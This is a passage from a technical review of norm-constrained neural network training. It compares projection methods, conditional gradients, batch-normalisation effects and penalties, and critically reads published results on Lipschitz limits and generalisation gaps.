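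To satisfy several limits, one can project onto each permitted set in turn and repeat. If the sets are closed and convex and have a point in common, alternating orthogonal projections converge to a common point, though not necessarily the nearest one. For example, diag(3, 1) exceeds both a spectral limit of 2 and a (2,1) limit of 2.5, measured from zero. Clipping the singular values gives diag(2, 1), and the (2,1) projection then subtracts 0.25 from each entry. The result, diag(1.75, 0.75), satisfies both limits and lies 1.27 from the starting point. Projecting in the opposite order gives diag(2, 0.25), at a distance of 1.25. The nearest matrix that satisfies both is diag(2, 0.5), at a distance of 1.12.

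Dykstra's algorithm finds this nearest point. Before each projection onto a set, it adds back what the last projection onto the same set removed. In the example, successive rounds end at diag(1.75, 0.75), diag(1.88, 0.63) and diag(1.94, 0.56), approaching diag(2, 0.5). The algorithm needs more rounds, each with its own singular value decompositions.

These methods work only if some weights satisfy both limits. The Lipschitz limit restricts the size of the weights, and the distance limit restricts how far they can move from their starting values. If the starting weights are too large and the permitted change is too small, no weights can satisfy both. Graf and colleagues prevented this by rescaling each layer before training to make its Lipschitz constant equal the limit, so the starting weights satisfied both limits. Runs with different Lipschitz limits therefore also started from different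 weights, which could cause part of any difference in their results.

### How the type and timing of projection matter

In 2022, Graf and colleagues compared three ways of imposing both limits on a ResNet18 with CIFAR-10:

- one round of alternating orthogonal projections after every 15th update
- one round of alternating radial projections after every update
- ordinary training without limits, followed by 100 rounds of Dykstra's algorithm on the finished network

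Orthogonal projection during training allowed the tightest limits without a drop in test accuracy. Graf and colleagues had expected this, because orthogonal projections divert the weights less from the path that training would otherwise take. Projecting only at the end did not work, because the trained weights were already too far from the permitted set. Dykstra's algorithm finds the nearest permitted weights in Euclidean distance, but a network can lose most of its accuracy when its weights are moved that far, and no further training follows to restore it.

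The radial runs also projected 15 times as often, because radial projection takes little enough computation to run after every update, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of projection type. Alternating radial projections are not guaranteed to reach a point that satisfies both limits, although they did in these runs. All the runs used one network and one dataset, and they differed in their limits rather than their random seed. Still, the outcome agrees with the small example above, where radial projection alone raised the training loss. If a network fits poorly under radial projection, one that fits better may exist within the same limits.

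Between projections, the weights can leave the permitted set. The ResNet18 runs had about 39,000 updates and 2,600 projections, which was enough to keep the weights close to the set. After the last update, 15 more rounds of projection made sure the final network satisfied the limits.

The same approach worked less well on an 11-layer convolutional network without shortcuts. Graf and colleagues projected its weights after every 10th update, but they exceeded the limits for most of training and met them only near the end, when the learning rate was small. This network's initial learning rate was ten times higher than the ResNet18's, so its weights could move further between projections. The limits were also much tighter relative to the norms the network reached without them.

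The final 11-layer network satisfied its limits, so the capacity bounds cover it. For most of the run, however, training could move the weights outside those limits. The experiment shows that networks with certain errors exist within the limits, but it provides less evidence about training that stays within them throughout. Graf and colleagues suggest that more frequent projection might have allowed even tighter limits.

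### Conditional gradients: training without projection

Another way to enforce a limit is to keep the weights inside the permitted set throughout training. The conditional-gradient (Frank-Wolfe) method does this by taking weighted averages of points in the set. Ravi, Dinh and colleagues (2019) adapted it to deep networks in *Explicitly Imposing Constraints in Deep Networks via Conditional Gradients Gives Improved Generalization*.

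At each step, the method treats the loss as a plane with the slope given by the gradient G, and finds the permitted matrix S at which this plane is lowest. It then moves part of the way there:

W ← ηW + (1 − η)S,

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Both W and S satisfy the limit, and the permitted set is convex, so any weighted average of the two satisfies it as well.

The matrix S depends on the norm. Suppose W = diag(1, 1), G = diag(3, 1), η = 0.9 and the limit is 2. The nuclear norm in the last row of the table is the sum of the singular values.

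| Limited norm | S | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | diag(−1.90, −0.63) | diag(0.71, 0.84) |
| Spectral | diag(−2, −2) | diag(0.70, 0.70) |
| Nuclear | diag(−2, 0) | diag(0.70, 0.90) |

Under a Frobenius limit, S is the negative gradient rescaled to the limit, and the step takes about as much computation as radial projection. Under a spectral limit, S keeps the directions of the gradient but sets all its singular values to the limit. The Muon optimiser, used for transformers, approximates such a matrix. Under a nuclear limit, S uses only the gradient's largest singular value and its direction.

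The main computational advantage of the conditional-gradient method appears with the nuclear norm. Orthogonal projection onto a nuclear limit needs a full singular value decomposition at every step, while the conditional-gradient method needs only the leading direction, which the power method can find. Ravi and colleagues concluded that projection is not viable in practice for this limit. The later ResNet18 runs by Graf and colleagues suggest that full decompositions are practical for a network of that size, at least if they are done only every 15th update.

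The method also has disadvantages. S generally lies on the boundary of the permitted set, however small the gradient is, so η has to approach 1 for the weights to settle. Every step also shrinks the old weights by the factor η, much as weight decay does. For a limit on the sum of all absolute weights, S has only one nonzero entry, so each step pushes one weight and only shrinks the rest. For a limit on the largest absolute weight, S depends only on the signs of the gradient. Ravi and colleagues regard the standard method as inefficient in both cases because it discards so much of the gradient.

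A 2019 paper reported that its method for training with a norm limit reduced the test error of a residual network from 8% to 6% with fewer than half the parameters. Because the network's size changed along with the training method, the result does not show how much the limit contributed.

### When a satisfied limit does not restrict the function

A limit on a network's weights may not restrict the function the network computes if another part of the network restores the scale, as batch normalisation often does. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both estimated from training examples, and then multiplies by a learned gain γ. If a projection halves the weights of the preceding layer, the standard deviation halves too, so the normalised output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

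The Lipschitz constants show the same effect. Gouk and colleagues note that, after training, batch normalisation multiplies each unit by a fixed number, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the units. Halving the weights of the preceding layer halves that layer's constant and doubles the batch normalisation constant, so their product does not change.

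Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, argues that normalisation reduces Lipschitz constants, exponentially so when a network has many normalisation layers. Than assumes that the inputs to these layers have large variances. A tight weight limit tends to make the variances small, and Than's formulas then give a large constant. For layer normalisation, which uses the mean and variance across the units of a single example, the upper bound on the constant is 1/√(v + ε), where v is the smallest variance over all inputs and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. If v is zero and ε is 0.00001, a common setting, the bound is 316.

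(For batch normalisation with all gains equal to 1, Than's lemma gives the Lipschitz constant as the Euclidean length of the list of scaling factors. The exact constant is the largest factor in the list. With 64 units of variance 1, the lemma gives about 8, although the layer does not stretch distances at all.)

Gouk and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting the batch normalisation layer too. After each update, their program computes the layer's Lipschitz constant and reduces γ if the constant exceeds λ. It uses a running average of the variance because an estimate from a single small batch is noisy. A convolution followed by batch normalisation then has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ².

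Graf and colleagues objected that such a limit can prevent the layer from normalising its input, since a signal with small variance must be multiplied by a large factor. They removed normalisation from both their constrained and unconstrained networks. This makes the comparison between the two fair, but it noticeably raised the test error, and neither is as accurate as a standard ResNet18.

Dropout, by contrast, can make a limit tighter than its stated value. Gouk and colleagues discuss a version that switches off random units during training and multiplies the activations at test time by the share of units that stayed on. If that share is one half, the layer's Lipschitz constant at test time is half its training value. Gouk and colleagues therefore expected that λ might have to be higher with dropout.

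Scale can also move between ReLU layers. For any positive number α, ReLU(αx) equals α ReLU(x), so halving one layer's weights and offsets and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged. A limit on the first layer alone does not restrict the function, because the next layer's weights can grow to compensate. Every layer therefore needs a limit, including the last. Graf and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights, which gave it a Lipschitz constant of 1.05 for ten classes and prevented it from compensating for limits on earlier layers.

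One could instead limit the product of the layer norms. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, argues that separate limits are needlessly strict. For two layers with one weight each, a limit of 1 on the product allows the weights 10 and 0.1, while separate limits of 1 do not. But the set of weights with a limited product is not convex, and projecting onto it is difficult.

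In a plain ReLU chain, however, the product limit does not permit any additional functions. Rescaling the layers can turn norms of 10 and 0.1 into 1 and 1 without changing the output, and it can equalise the norms in a chain of any length. The product limit only allows more choices of weights, which might make training easier. This argument does not apply to residual blocks, because the shortcut passes its input on at a fixed scale.

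Couellan tested the idea with penalties instead of limits, on a small network that predicted house prices in Boston. A penalty on the product of the layers' norms gave lower training and held-out errors than a penalty on each layer's norm. It also gave a lower training error than no penalty. The unpenalised network could have learned the same function, so a tighter restriction on the function cannot explain the lower training error. The product of the reported norms was also higher with the product penalty (12.3) than without any penalty (10.0). The penalty probably helped the optimiser in some other way.

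### Tighter surrogates for the Lipschitz constant

Scale can also move between layers one hidden unit at a time, which does change the product of norms. In an earlier example, one layer doubled the first coordinate and halved the second, and the next layer did the reverse, so the product of their spectral norms was 4. With a ReLU between them, halving the first unit's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight, and doing the opposite for the second unit, turns both layers into the identity. The function is the same, but the product is now 1, so a limit of 2 on the product would allow the rescaled weights and forbid the original ones.

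Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, measured how much of the product's looseness comes from such rescaling. For a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, the product of norms was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of the hidden units reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method, which uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, gave a bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes. Rescaling therefore achieved 54% of the semidefinite method's reduction.

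They also argue that the product becomes a tighter bound when training pushes it down. Their proof covers a simplified case, a chain of linear layers that together compute the identity. The smallest product such a chain can have is exactly 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. A larger network can usually compute nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, so training could reduce the product without changing the function much. The enormous gaps between the product and the true constant described in earlier sections mostly come from networks trained without pressure to reduce the product.

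Kuang and colleagues add μ times the product to the loss, and from time to time multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the limit. For example, μ doubles when the product is twice the limit. The product repeatedly crosses the limit in both directions during training, so they count only the steps at which the network satisfies it.

They compared this approach with networks that satisfy their limit by construction. One such design, Convex Potential Layers, computes

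x − (2/‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The sum rule for residual blocks bounds this layer's Lipschitz constant by 3, but the constant is at most 1 because the slope of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Every choice of W satisfies the limit, so no projection is necessary.

On MNIST, the method with the lower training loss depended on how tight the limit was. With a Lipschitz limit of 10 for the whole network, an ordinary ReLU network trained on the product bound reached a training loss of 0.0033, compared with 0.0003 for Convex Potential Layers. With a limit of 100, the ReLU network did better, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Kuang and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with a pair of outputs, the cosine and the sine of each input. This pair preserves the length of any very small change in the input, which removes one source of looseness in the bound. It gave the lowest training loss at seven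 of the ten limits tested.

On this easy dataset, the choice of bound greatly changed the measured training loss but barely affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. On harder data, however, a loose bound could make a Lipschitz limit appear to reduce performance more than it has to.

### How often penalties break the limit

A penalty is easier to program than a projection, but a given limit may have no penalty weight that produces the same network. Ravi and colleagues explain this as a property of nonconvex losses. Suppose training can reach three networks, with norms 1, 2 and 3 and losses 10, 8 and 0. Under a limit of 2, the best choice is the network with norm 2. With a penalty of μ times the norm, this network beats the one with norm 1 only if μ is below 2 and the one with norm 3 only if μ is above 8, so no value of μ selects it.

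A penalty can also leave the limit broken. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) measured how often this happened. The limit applied to an embedding network, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, rather than to the norms of the network's layers. For each training image, they made a neighbour by adding random noise, and penalised the network if the distance between the two outputs was more than 0.032 times the distance between the two images. The table shows the share of pairs that still broke the limit at the end of training, and the accuracy on held-out images, for three penalty weights. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes.

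| Data | Pairs over the limit (weight 1 / 10 / 100) | Accuracy (weight 1 / 10 / 100) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87% / 25% / 4% | 98.5% / 98.3% / 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 95% / 40% | 78.1% / 75.5% / 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 98% / 55% / 13% | 76.4% / 66.5% / 30.7% |

Even the heaviest penalty left violations on all three datasets. With a penalty weight of 10, the value Khan and colleagues used in their main experiments, the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, 2.5 times the limit. These figures understate the violations, because a random neighbour rarely lies in the direction the network stretches most.

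The effect of stricter enforcement on accuracy depended on the dataset. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNIST, but by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on Imagenette at a weight of 10 to slower convergence within the fixed 50 epochs (passes through the training data). If they are right, the penalised network was less accurate mainly because it fitted its training images less well, and longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

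## Limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant

The simplest form of norm-constrained training limits the operator norm of each layer separately. Gouk and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in their 2018 preprint and again in the 2021 journal version. They used radial projection and compared the operator norms for the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the infinity-norm.

They used two kinds of image network. VGG networks are plain chains of convolutional layers, and the version for CIFAR images, VGG19, has 19 layers of weights. Wide residual networks have shortcuts and unusually many channels per layer. Besides CIFAR-10, the datasets included CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 classes, and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. They also used SINS-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They had introduced it in a 2018 paper on MaxGain, a related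 method that constrains the size of activations instead of weight norms. SINS-10 has ten separate parts, each with 9,000 training images and 1,000 test images, so researchers can check whether a difference between two methods is larger than chance would explain.

### Test accuracy with and without limits

In the journal version, an automated search chose separate limits for convolutional, fully connected and batch normalisation layers, based on accuracy on held-out images. Every network used batch normalisation. The table shows mean test accuracy in percent over five random seeds or, for SINS-10, over its ten parts.

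| Data | Network | No limit | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 90.43 | 92.48 | 92.57 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | 95.13 | 95.34 | 95.32 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 65.46 | 69.59 | 68.25 | 69.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | 77.94 | 78.16 | 79.00 | 79.39 |
| SVHN | VGG | 96.90 | 97.17 | 96.94 | 97.35 |
| SVHN | Wide residual | 97.97 | 98.00 | 97.93 | 98.03 |
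| SINS-10 | VGG | 63.73 | 71.24 | 69.96 | 70.92 |
| SINS-10 | Wide residual | 68.26 | 72.85 | 75.89 | 74.09 |

Mean accuracy was higher with a limit in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On SINS-10 the gains were between 4.6 and 7.6 points, and all six were statistically significant. The wide residual networks gained at most 1.5 points on the two CIFAR datasets, and on SVHN their differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. The search could also choose limits too loose to have any effect, whereas the networks without limits had no such setting to tune. A tuned limit should therefore rarely do much worse than no limit, so very small gains are weak evidence that limits help.

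Gouk and colleagues concluded that the 2-norm was the most consistently competitive choice for natural images. The table gives little support for that conclusion, because the infinity-norm was best in four rows and the other two norms in two rows each. The 2-norm also took the most computation. An epoch of VGG19 training on CIFAR-10 took 40 seconds without limits, 42 with the 1-norm or infinity-norm, and 52 with the 2-norm.

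The journal version reports test accuracy but not training accuracy, so the effect on the generalisation gap is unknown. For example, the 1-norm limit lowered the test error of VGG19 on CIFAR-100 from 34.5% to 30.4%, but the gap could have shrunk or grown. If the network without limits had no training errors, its gap was 34.5 points, and the limit reduced it by at least 4.1 points, or more if it also raised training error. If the network without limits had a training error of 5%, and the limit somehow helped the optimiser remove it, the gap grew by 0.9 points.

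### Larger gains with batch normalisation

For networks without batch normalisation, the 2018 preprint has separate results that the journal version leaves out. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the VGG networks and for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The ranges cover the three norms.

| Data | No batch norm, no limit | No batch norm, limit | Batch norm, no limit | Batch norm, limit |
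|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.39 | 88.33–88.98 | 90.45 | 92.05–93.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.14 | 57.51–58.09 | 64.17 | 68.94–70.19 |
| SVHN | 96.95 | 96.59–97.13 | 96.90 | 97.91–98.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49 | 91.64–91.89 | 91.30 | 92.27–92.43 |

Limits alone raised accuracy by at most 2 points and sometimes lowered it slightly. With batch normalisation, they added 4.8 to 6.0 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the norm, and about 1 to 3 on the other datasets. The contrast was clearer on some tables of numerical data, where Gouk and colleagues used fully connected networks with two hidden layers. On the vowel dataset, the infinity-norm limit lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 76.4% without batch normalisation but raised it from 86.2% to 90.9% with it.

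One possible reason is a change in the effective learning rate. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, so shrinking them mainly makes later updates larger in proportion to the weights. The preprint cites a 2017 result by van Laarhoven that weight decay has no regularising benefit alongside batch normalisation and only changes the effective learning rate. A norm limit could have a similar effect. This may not be the whole explanation, because Gouk and colleagues also limited the batch normalisation layers, which restricts the function the network computes. They did not test whether a network without limits would gain as much from a higher learning rate.

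The gains with batch normalisation were smaller in the journal version. On CIFAR-100, the 2-norm limit added 6.0 points to VGG19's accuracy in the preprint but 2.8 in the journal. On SVHN, the largest gain for the VGG network fell from 1.1 points to 0.45. The preprint gives single accuracies without a measure of variation, while the journal gives means over five seeds. Gouk and colleagues also used a slightly different optimiser for the VGG networks in the journal version. A later revision of the preprint already has the journal's image results. The journal figures are more reliable, but only the preprint shows the limits' effect without batch normalisation.

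### Tighter and looser limits

In the introduction to the preprint, Gouk and colleagues write that the generalisation gap is very small under a small limit and widens as the limit increases. But their figure shows only accuracy on held-out images. In the journal version, they describe the same effect as a change in capacity and no longer mention the gap.

For the journal version, they multiplied all the tuned limits of a VGG19 network by a common factor and retrained it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell steeply when the limits were slightly too tight, and at a factor of 0.6 the network with 1-norm limits did not converge at all. As the factor rose above its best value, accuracy fell slowly to about the same level as without limits. The steep fall is less surprising because the limits multiply across layers. With 19 layers of weights, a factor of 0.8 lowers the cap on the network's Lipschitz constant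 69-fold, even before counting the batch normalisation layers.

The failure to converge suggests that tight limits made the training images hard to fit, as they did in a toy experiment with a sine curve. The slow decline at looser limits is consistent with the usual explanation that loosening the limit allows more overfitting. Confirming this would require the training accuracy, because the decline alone does not show how the generalisation gap changed.

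The effect of the limits also depends on how long a network trains. In the preprint's learning curves for wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, networks without limits had much higher test accuracy during the first 120 epochs. The networks with limits caught up only after the learning rate had fallen substantially. A shorter experiment with a constant learning rate could therefore have made the limits look harmful.

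### Penalising the spectral norm instead

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a loss penalty proportional to the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. For convolutions, they used the spectral norm of the flattened kernel, which can be far below the layer's true norm. They argued that this penalty should interfere less with training fit than ordinary weight decay, because it acts only on each matrix's largest singular value, while weight decay shrinks every singular value.

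They compared the spectral penalty with weight decay and with no penalty, using batches of 64 or 4,096 images. With large batches, the spectral penalty gave the highest test accuracy for all four combinations of network and dataset. With small batches, weight decay was slightly better for the two networks trained on CIFAR-100.

Yoshida and Miyato define the generalisation gap in an unusual way. They chose a test accuracy that every method could exceed, then took the smallest difference between training and test accuracy while the network was above that threshold. This is usually not the gap of the finished network. They also report that every method reached more than 95% training accuracy, which gives a minimum for the gap at the end of training. The table shows the reported gap and this minimum for DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, on CIFAR-100.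 All values are in percent or percentage points.

| Batch size | Method | Test accuracy | Reported gap | Minimum final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No penalty | 67.5 | 31.7 | 27.5 |
| 64 | Weight decay | 71.8 | 8.0 | 23.2 |
| 64 | Spectral penalty | 70.9 | 9.5 | 24.1 |
| 4,096 | No penalty | 63.9 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| 4,096 | Weight decay | 67.1 | 11.1 | 27.9 |
| 4,096 | Spectral penalty | 69.7 | 5.1 | 25.3 |

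With large batches, the reported gap under the spectral penalty was 5.1 points, but the finished network had a gap of at least 25.3 points. The definition also favours networks that fit slowly, because two networks just above the threshold have nearly the same test accuracy, so the one with the smaller gap is the one that fits its training data less well at that moment.

The accuracies themselves are better evidence that the penalty reduced the gap. With large batches, the penalty raised DenseNet's test accuracy by 5.8 points, while the final training accuracies with and without the penalty differed by at most 5 points. If the test accuracies also come from the end of training, the final gap shrank by between 0.8 and 10.8 points.

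The penalty did less well in the later tests by Gouk and colleagues. In the journal version, it lowered the accuracy of VGG19 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by less than 0.3 points in each case. It also reduced the layers' norms less than a 2-norm limit did. In the preprint, a wide residual network with the penalty scored 9% on SVHN because training did not converge, but the same combination scored 98% in the journal version. The preprint score is therefore weak evidence against the penalty.

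### Small training sets

The gains in the first table, measured as a share of the test error, do not follow the size of the dataset. For the VGG networks, the best limit removed 21% of the test error on SINS-10, 22% on CIFAR-10, 12% on CIFAR-100 and 15% on SVHN, by far the largest dataset. The large absolute gains on SINS-10, which has 9,000 training images, do seem to support the view that limits help more when there are few training examples, as one would expect because the gap is then usually larger.

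These datasets differ in much more than size, so a better test is to vary the amount of data from a single source. Gouk and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, starting with 5,000 images. With the smallest subset, VGG networks with limits were about 10 points more accurate than the weaker alternatives, and the difference shrank as the subsets grew. For wide residual networks, the spectral penalty did very well on small subsets but lost its advantage on larger ones. On SINS-10, it also beat all three limits for the wide residual network, with 76.9% accuracy, but had almost no effect on the VGG network.

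In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019) trained networks on as few as 1,000 images. They used an 11-layer VGG network and a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, to keep it from interfering with the spectral norms, which they limited by orthogonal projection. When they imposed the final limit from the start, training hardly reduced the loss, so they began with a loose limit and tightened it over the first few epochs.

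They also tested a penalty on the steepest slope of the network at the training images in each batch. Unlike a limit on layer norms, this penalty acts directly on the function the network computes, but only near the training data. The table shows test accuracy in percent for networks trained without data augmentation by random crops and flips.

| Method | VGG, 1,000 images | ResNet18, 1,000 images | VGG, 5,000 images | ResNet18, 5,000 images |
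|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95 | 37.09 | 58.56 | 53.33 |
| Spectral penalty | 45.06 | 39.63 | 62.45 | 54.04 |
| Spectral limit | 46.70 | 37.28 | 63.81 | 55.60 |
| Slope penalty | 46.37 | 44.97 | 60.17 | 57.92 |

Bietti and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on ten new random subsets. The spectral limit was significantly better than weight decay for the VGG network at both sizes and for ResNet18 with 5,000 images, but not for ResNet18 with 1,000. For both networks in the table, the gain from the limit was larger with 5,000 images than with 1,000, so less data did not always mean a larger benefit. (With data augmentation, this was true only of ResNet18.)

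For ResNet18, the slope penalty worked much better than the limit, especially with 1,000 images, perhaps because layer norms bound the slope so loosely. But the limit worked better for the VGG network with 5,000 images.

The largest improvement came when Bietti and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise related proteins, with 100 training sequences per task. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the networks averaged 0.58 over 51 tasks with the spectral limit, compared with 0.43 with weight decay.

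The difficulty with direct projection suggests that a tight limit from the start makes training data harder to fit, but the study reports only the final networks' test performance, not their training accuracy. The image networks in the main results also had an unrealistic advantage, because their settings were chosen using 10,000 labelled images when the networks were trained on only 1,000 or 5,000. The spectral limit still beat weight decay when settings were chosen using a more realistic 1,000 images.

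### Training and test accuracy together

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) reports both training and test accuracy for 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Most used adversarial training, which changes each training image slightly to raise the loss and then trains the network on the changed image. For the adversarially trained networks, both accuracies are for changed images. Such networks often have very large generalisation gaps.

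Farnia and colleagues' spectral normalisation sets a hard limit β on each layer's estimated spectral norm, using the same rescaling rule as Gouk and colleagues. Farnia and colleagues chose β from four to six values using 500 held-out images, and used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation in the main comparison.

In one check of how the gap changes with the limit, they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images altered by the projected gradient method, which takes 15 small steps to raise the loss. They then repeated the run, limiting the flattened-kernel norm instead of the true norm. This made the limit much looser, and the two convolutional layers ended with true spectral norms of 7.7 and 7.5 instead of 1.6.

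| Limit | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 52 points |
| 1.6 on the flattened kernel | 100% | 55% | 45 points |
| 1.6 on the true norm | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

The gap widened as the limit became looser, as Gouk and colleagues had predicted in their preprint. The looser limit reduced the gap by 7 points without lowering the rounded training accuracy. Tightening it reduced the gap by another 13 points, 8 from worse training fit and 5 from better held-out accuracy. In the same setting, weight decay gave an even smaller gap of 29 points, but its held-out accuracy was only 55%.

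The next table allows the same division for some of the 42 combinations. The fast gradient method is a form of adversarial training that changes each image in a single step. The small network has one hidden layer. Each arrow points from the result without a limit to the result with one.

| Network and training on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
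| AlexNet, ordinary | 100 → 100 | 79 → 79 | 21 → 21 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 100 → 100 | 80 → 83 | 20 → 17 |
| Small network, ordinary | 98 → 68 | 49 → 53 | 49 → 15 |
| AlexNet, projected gradient | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 | 49 → 30 |
| AlexNet, fast gradient (limit on largest pixel change) | 100 → 67 | 51 → 56 | 49 → 11 |
| Small network, fast gradient (limit on Euclidean length) | 60 → 60 | 36 → 46 | 24 → 14 |

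In the fifth row, the gap shrank by 38 points, but 33 of them came from higher training error and only 5 from lower test error. For the small network with ordinary training, 30 of the 34 points came from higher training error. These were the two largest reductions in the table, but AlexNet with projected gradients gained more test accuracy with a smaller one, so reporting the gap alone would be misleading.

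Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same in the other 11. In 14 of the 31, training accuracy was at least as high with the limit as without it, so test accuracy sometimes improved without a worse training fit. For a small network trained on MNIST with the fast gradient method, the limit raised training accuracy from 88% to 100% and test accuracy from 88% to 96%. The generalisation gap grew from 0 to 4 points even though both accuracies improved. The limit probably made optimisation easier in this case.

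Limits mattered less in ordinary training. In three of the ten ordinary combinations, performance on the held-out images was best with no limit, and two AlexNet variants on CIFAR-10 had the same accuracies with and without a limit. ResNet was the clearest case of a smaller generalisation gap at equal training accuracy, as its test accuracy rose by 3 points with a limit while its training accuracy stayed at 100%.

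Even this result does not establish equal training fit, because Farnia and colleagues give accuracies only to the nearest percentage point and do not report variation between runs. A Lipschitz limit also restricts the margins, so two networks that classify every training image correctly can have very different training losses. Neither Farnia and colleagues nor the other three teams report training loss alongside test error, so we cannot tell from their results whether a limit reduces the gap at equal training loss.

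## Joint limits on Lipschitz constants and group-norm distance

The experiments in the previous section limited how strongly each layer can stretch its input, but not how far its weights can move from their starting values. The norm-driven capacity bounds depend on both. In 2022, Graf and colleagues limited both in a residual network and reported training error alongside test error, so their results show how much of any reduction in the generalisation gap comes from a worse fit to the training data.

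### Two questions about excess capacity

Graf and colleagues defined excess capacity as the capacity a network can lose without doing worse on test images. They asked whether a network can match the test error of ordinary training at a much lower capacity, and whether a harder task needs more capacity. They measured capacity with their norm-driven and parameter-driven bounds on Rademacher complexity. All the values are vacuous as guarantees and are useful only for comparing networks.

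Their main network was a ResNet18, which has an opening convolution, eight residual blocks with two convolutions each, and a final layer that produces the class scores. They changed it in three ways:

- They removed batch normalisation and all offsets.
- In the blocks that halve the image size and double the number of channels, they replaced the shortcut with a fixed operation. It max-pools the input twice, the second time shifted by one pixel, and stacks the two results. Its Lipschitz constant is √2.
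- They fixed the weights of the final layer, with one weight vector per class at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. Earlier theoretical work had found that this arrangement minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.

With the new shortcuts and the fixed final layer, the network did as well as a standard ResNet18 without batch normalisation.

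The three tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Every run lasted 200 epochs, with batches of 256 images, a small weight decay and no data augmentation. The learning rate started at 0.003 and fell to a fifth of its value after each of epochs 60, 120 and 160. Graf and colleagues used the same settings for every run, chosen so that training would converge under the tightest limits.

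Networks without limits could have trained in far fewer epochs. The extra epochs probably did not distort the comparison much, because test error did not rise with further training. The norms also stayed almost constant once training error was close to zero, so the long schedule did not increase these networks' capacity.

### Choosing the limits

For the two CIFAR datasets, Graf and colleagues tried Lipschitz limits from 0.2 to 1.0 and distance limits from 20 to 90. For Tiny ImageNet, the ranges were 0.5 to 1.0 and 50 to 130. They set these ranges by finding limits at which test error first matched that of ordinary training, then tightening them step by step. They picked the most restrictive combination in each grid that kept test error no higher than without limits.

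The table compares these combinations with ordinary training. The Lipschitz constants and distances are medians over the layers.

| Data | Limits | Lipschitz constant | Distance | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1.63 | 60.3 | 0% | 24% | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 0.80 | 50.0 | 6% | 21% | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 2.17 | 129.1 | 0% | 54% | 54 |
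| CIFAR-100 | Both | 0.80 | 70.0 | 36% | 52% | 16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 3.05 | 287.3 | 0% | 62% | 62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Both | 0.80 | 130.0 | 41% | 62% | 21 |

A limit of 0.80 need not apply to every layer. The code published with *Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) accepts separate limits for four groups of layers. Its CIFAR-10 example sets the Lipschitz limit to 2.0 for the opening convolution, 0.8 for the layers inside the blocks, 1.4 for the shortcuts and 1.0 for the final layer.

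The two limits had unequal effects. When the Lipschitz limit was loose enough, though still well below the Lipschitz constants reached without limits, tightening the distance limit barely lowered test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the loosest distance limit of 90 was above the median distance of 60.3 that the network reached without limits, so the Lipschitz limit was probably the main constraint at that end of the grid.

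### Where the smaller gap came from

On CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap fell by 38 points, 36 from higher training error and 2 from lower test error. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 9 points, 6 from higher training error and 3 from lower test error. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell by 41 points, all from higher training error.

Graf and colleagues correctly describe the result as smaller generalisation gaps at equal test accuracy, but at equal test error a smaller gap can only come from higher training error. On Tiny ImageNet, the network with limits misclassified 41% of the photographs it had trained on and made as many mistakes on new photographs as the network without limits. Its training error was therefore a better guide to its test error than the other network's was.

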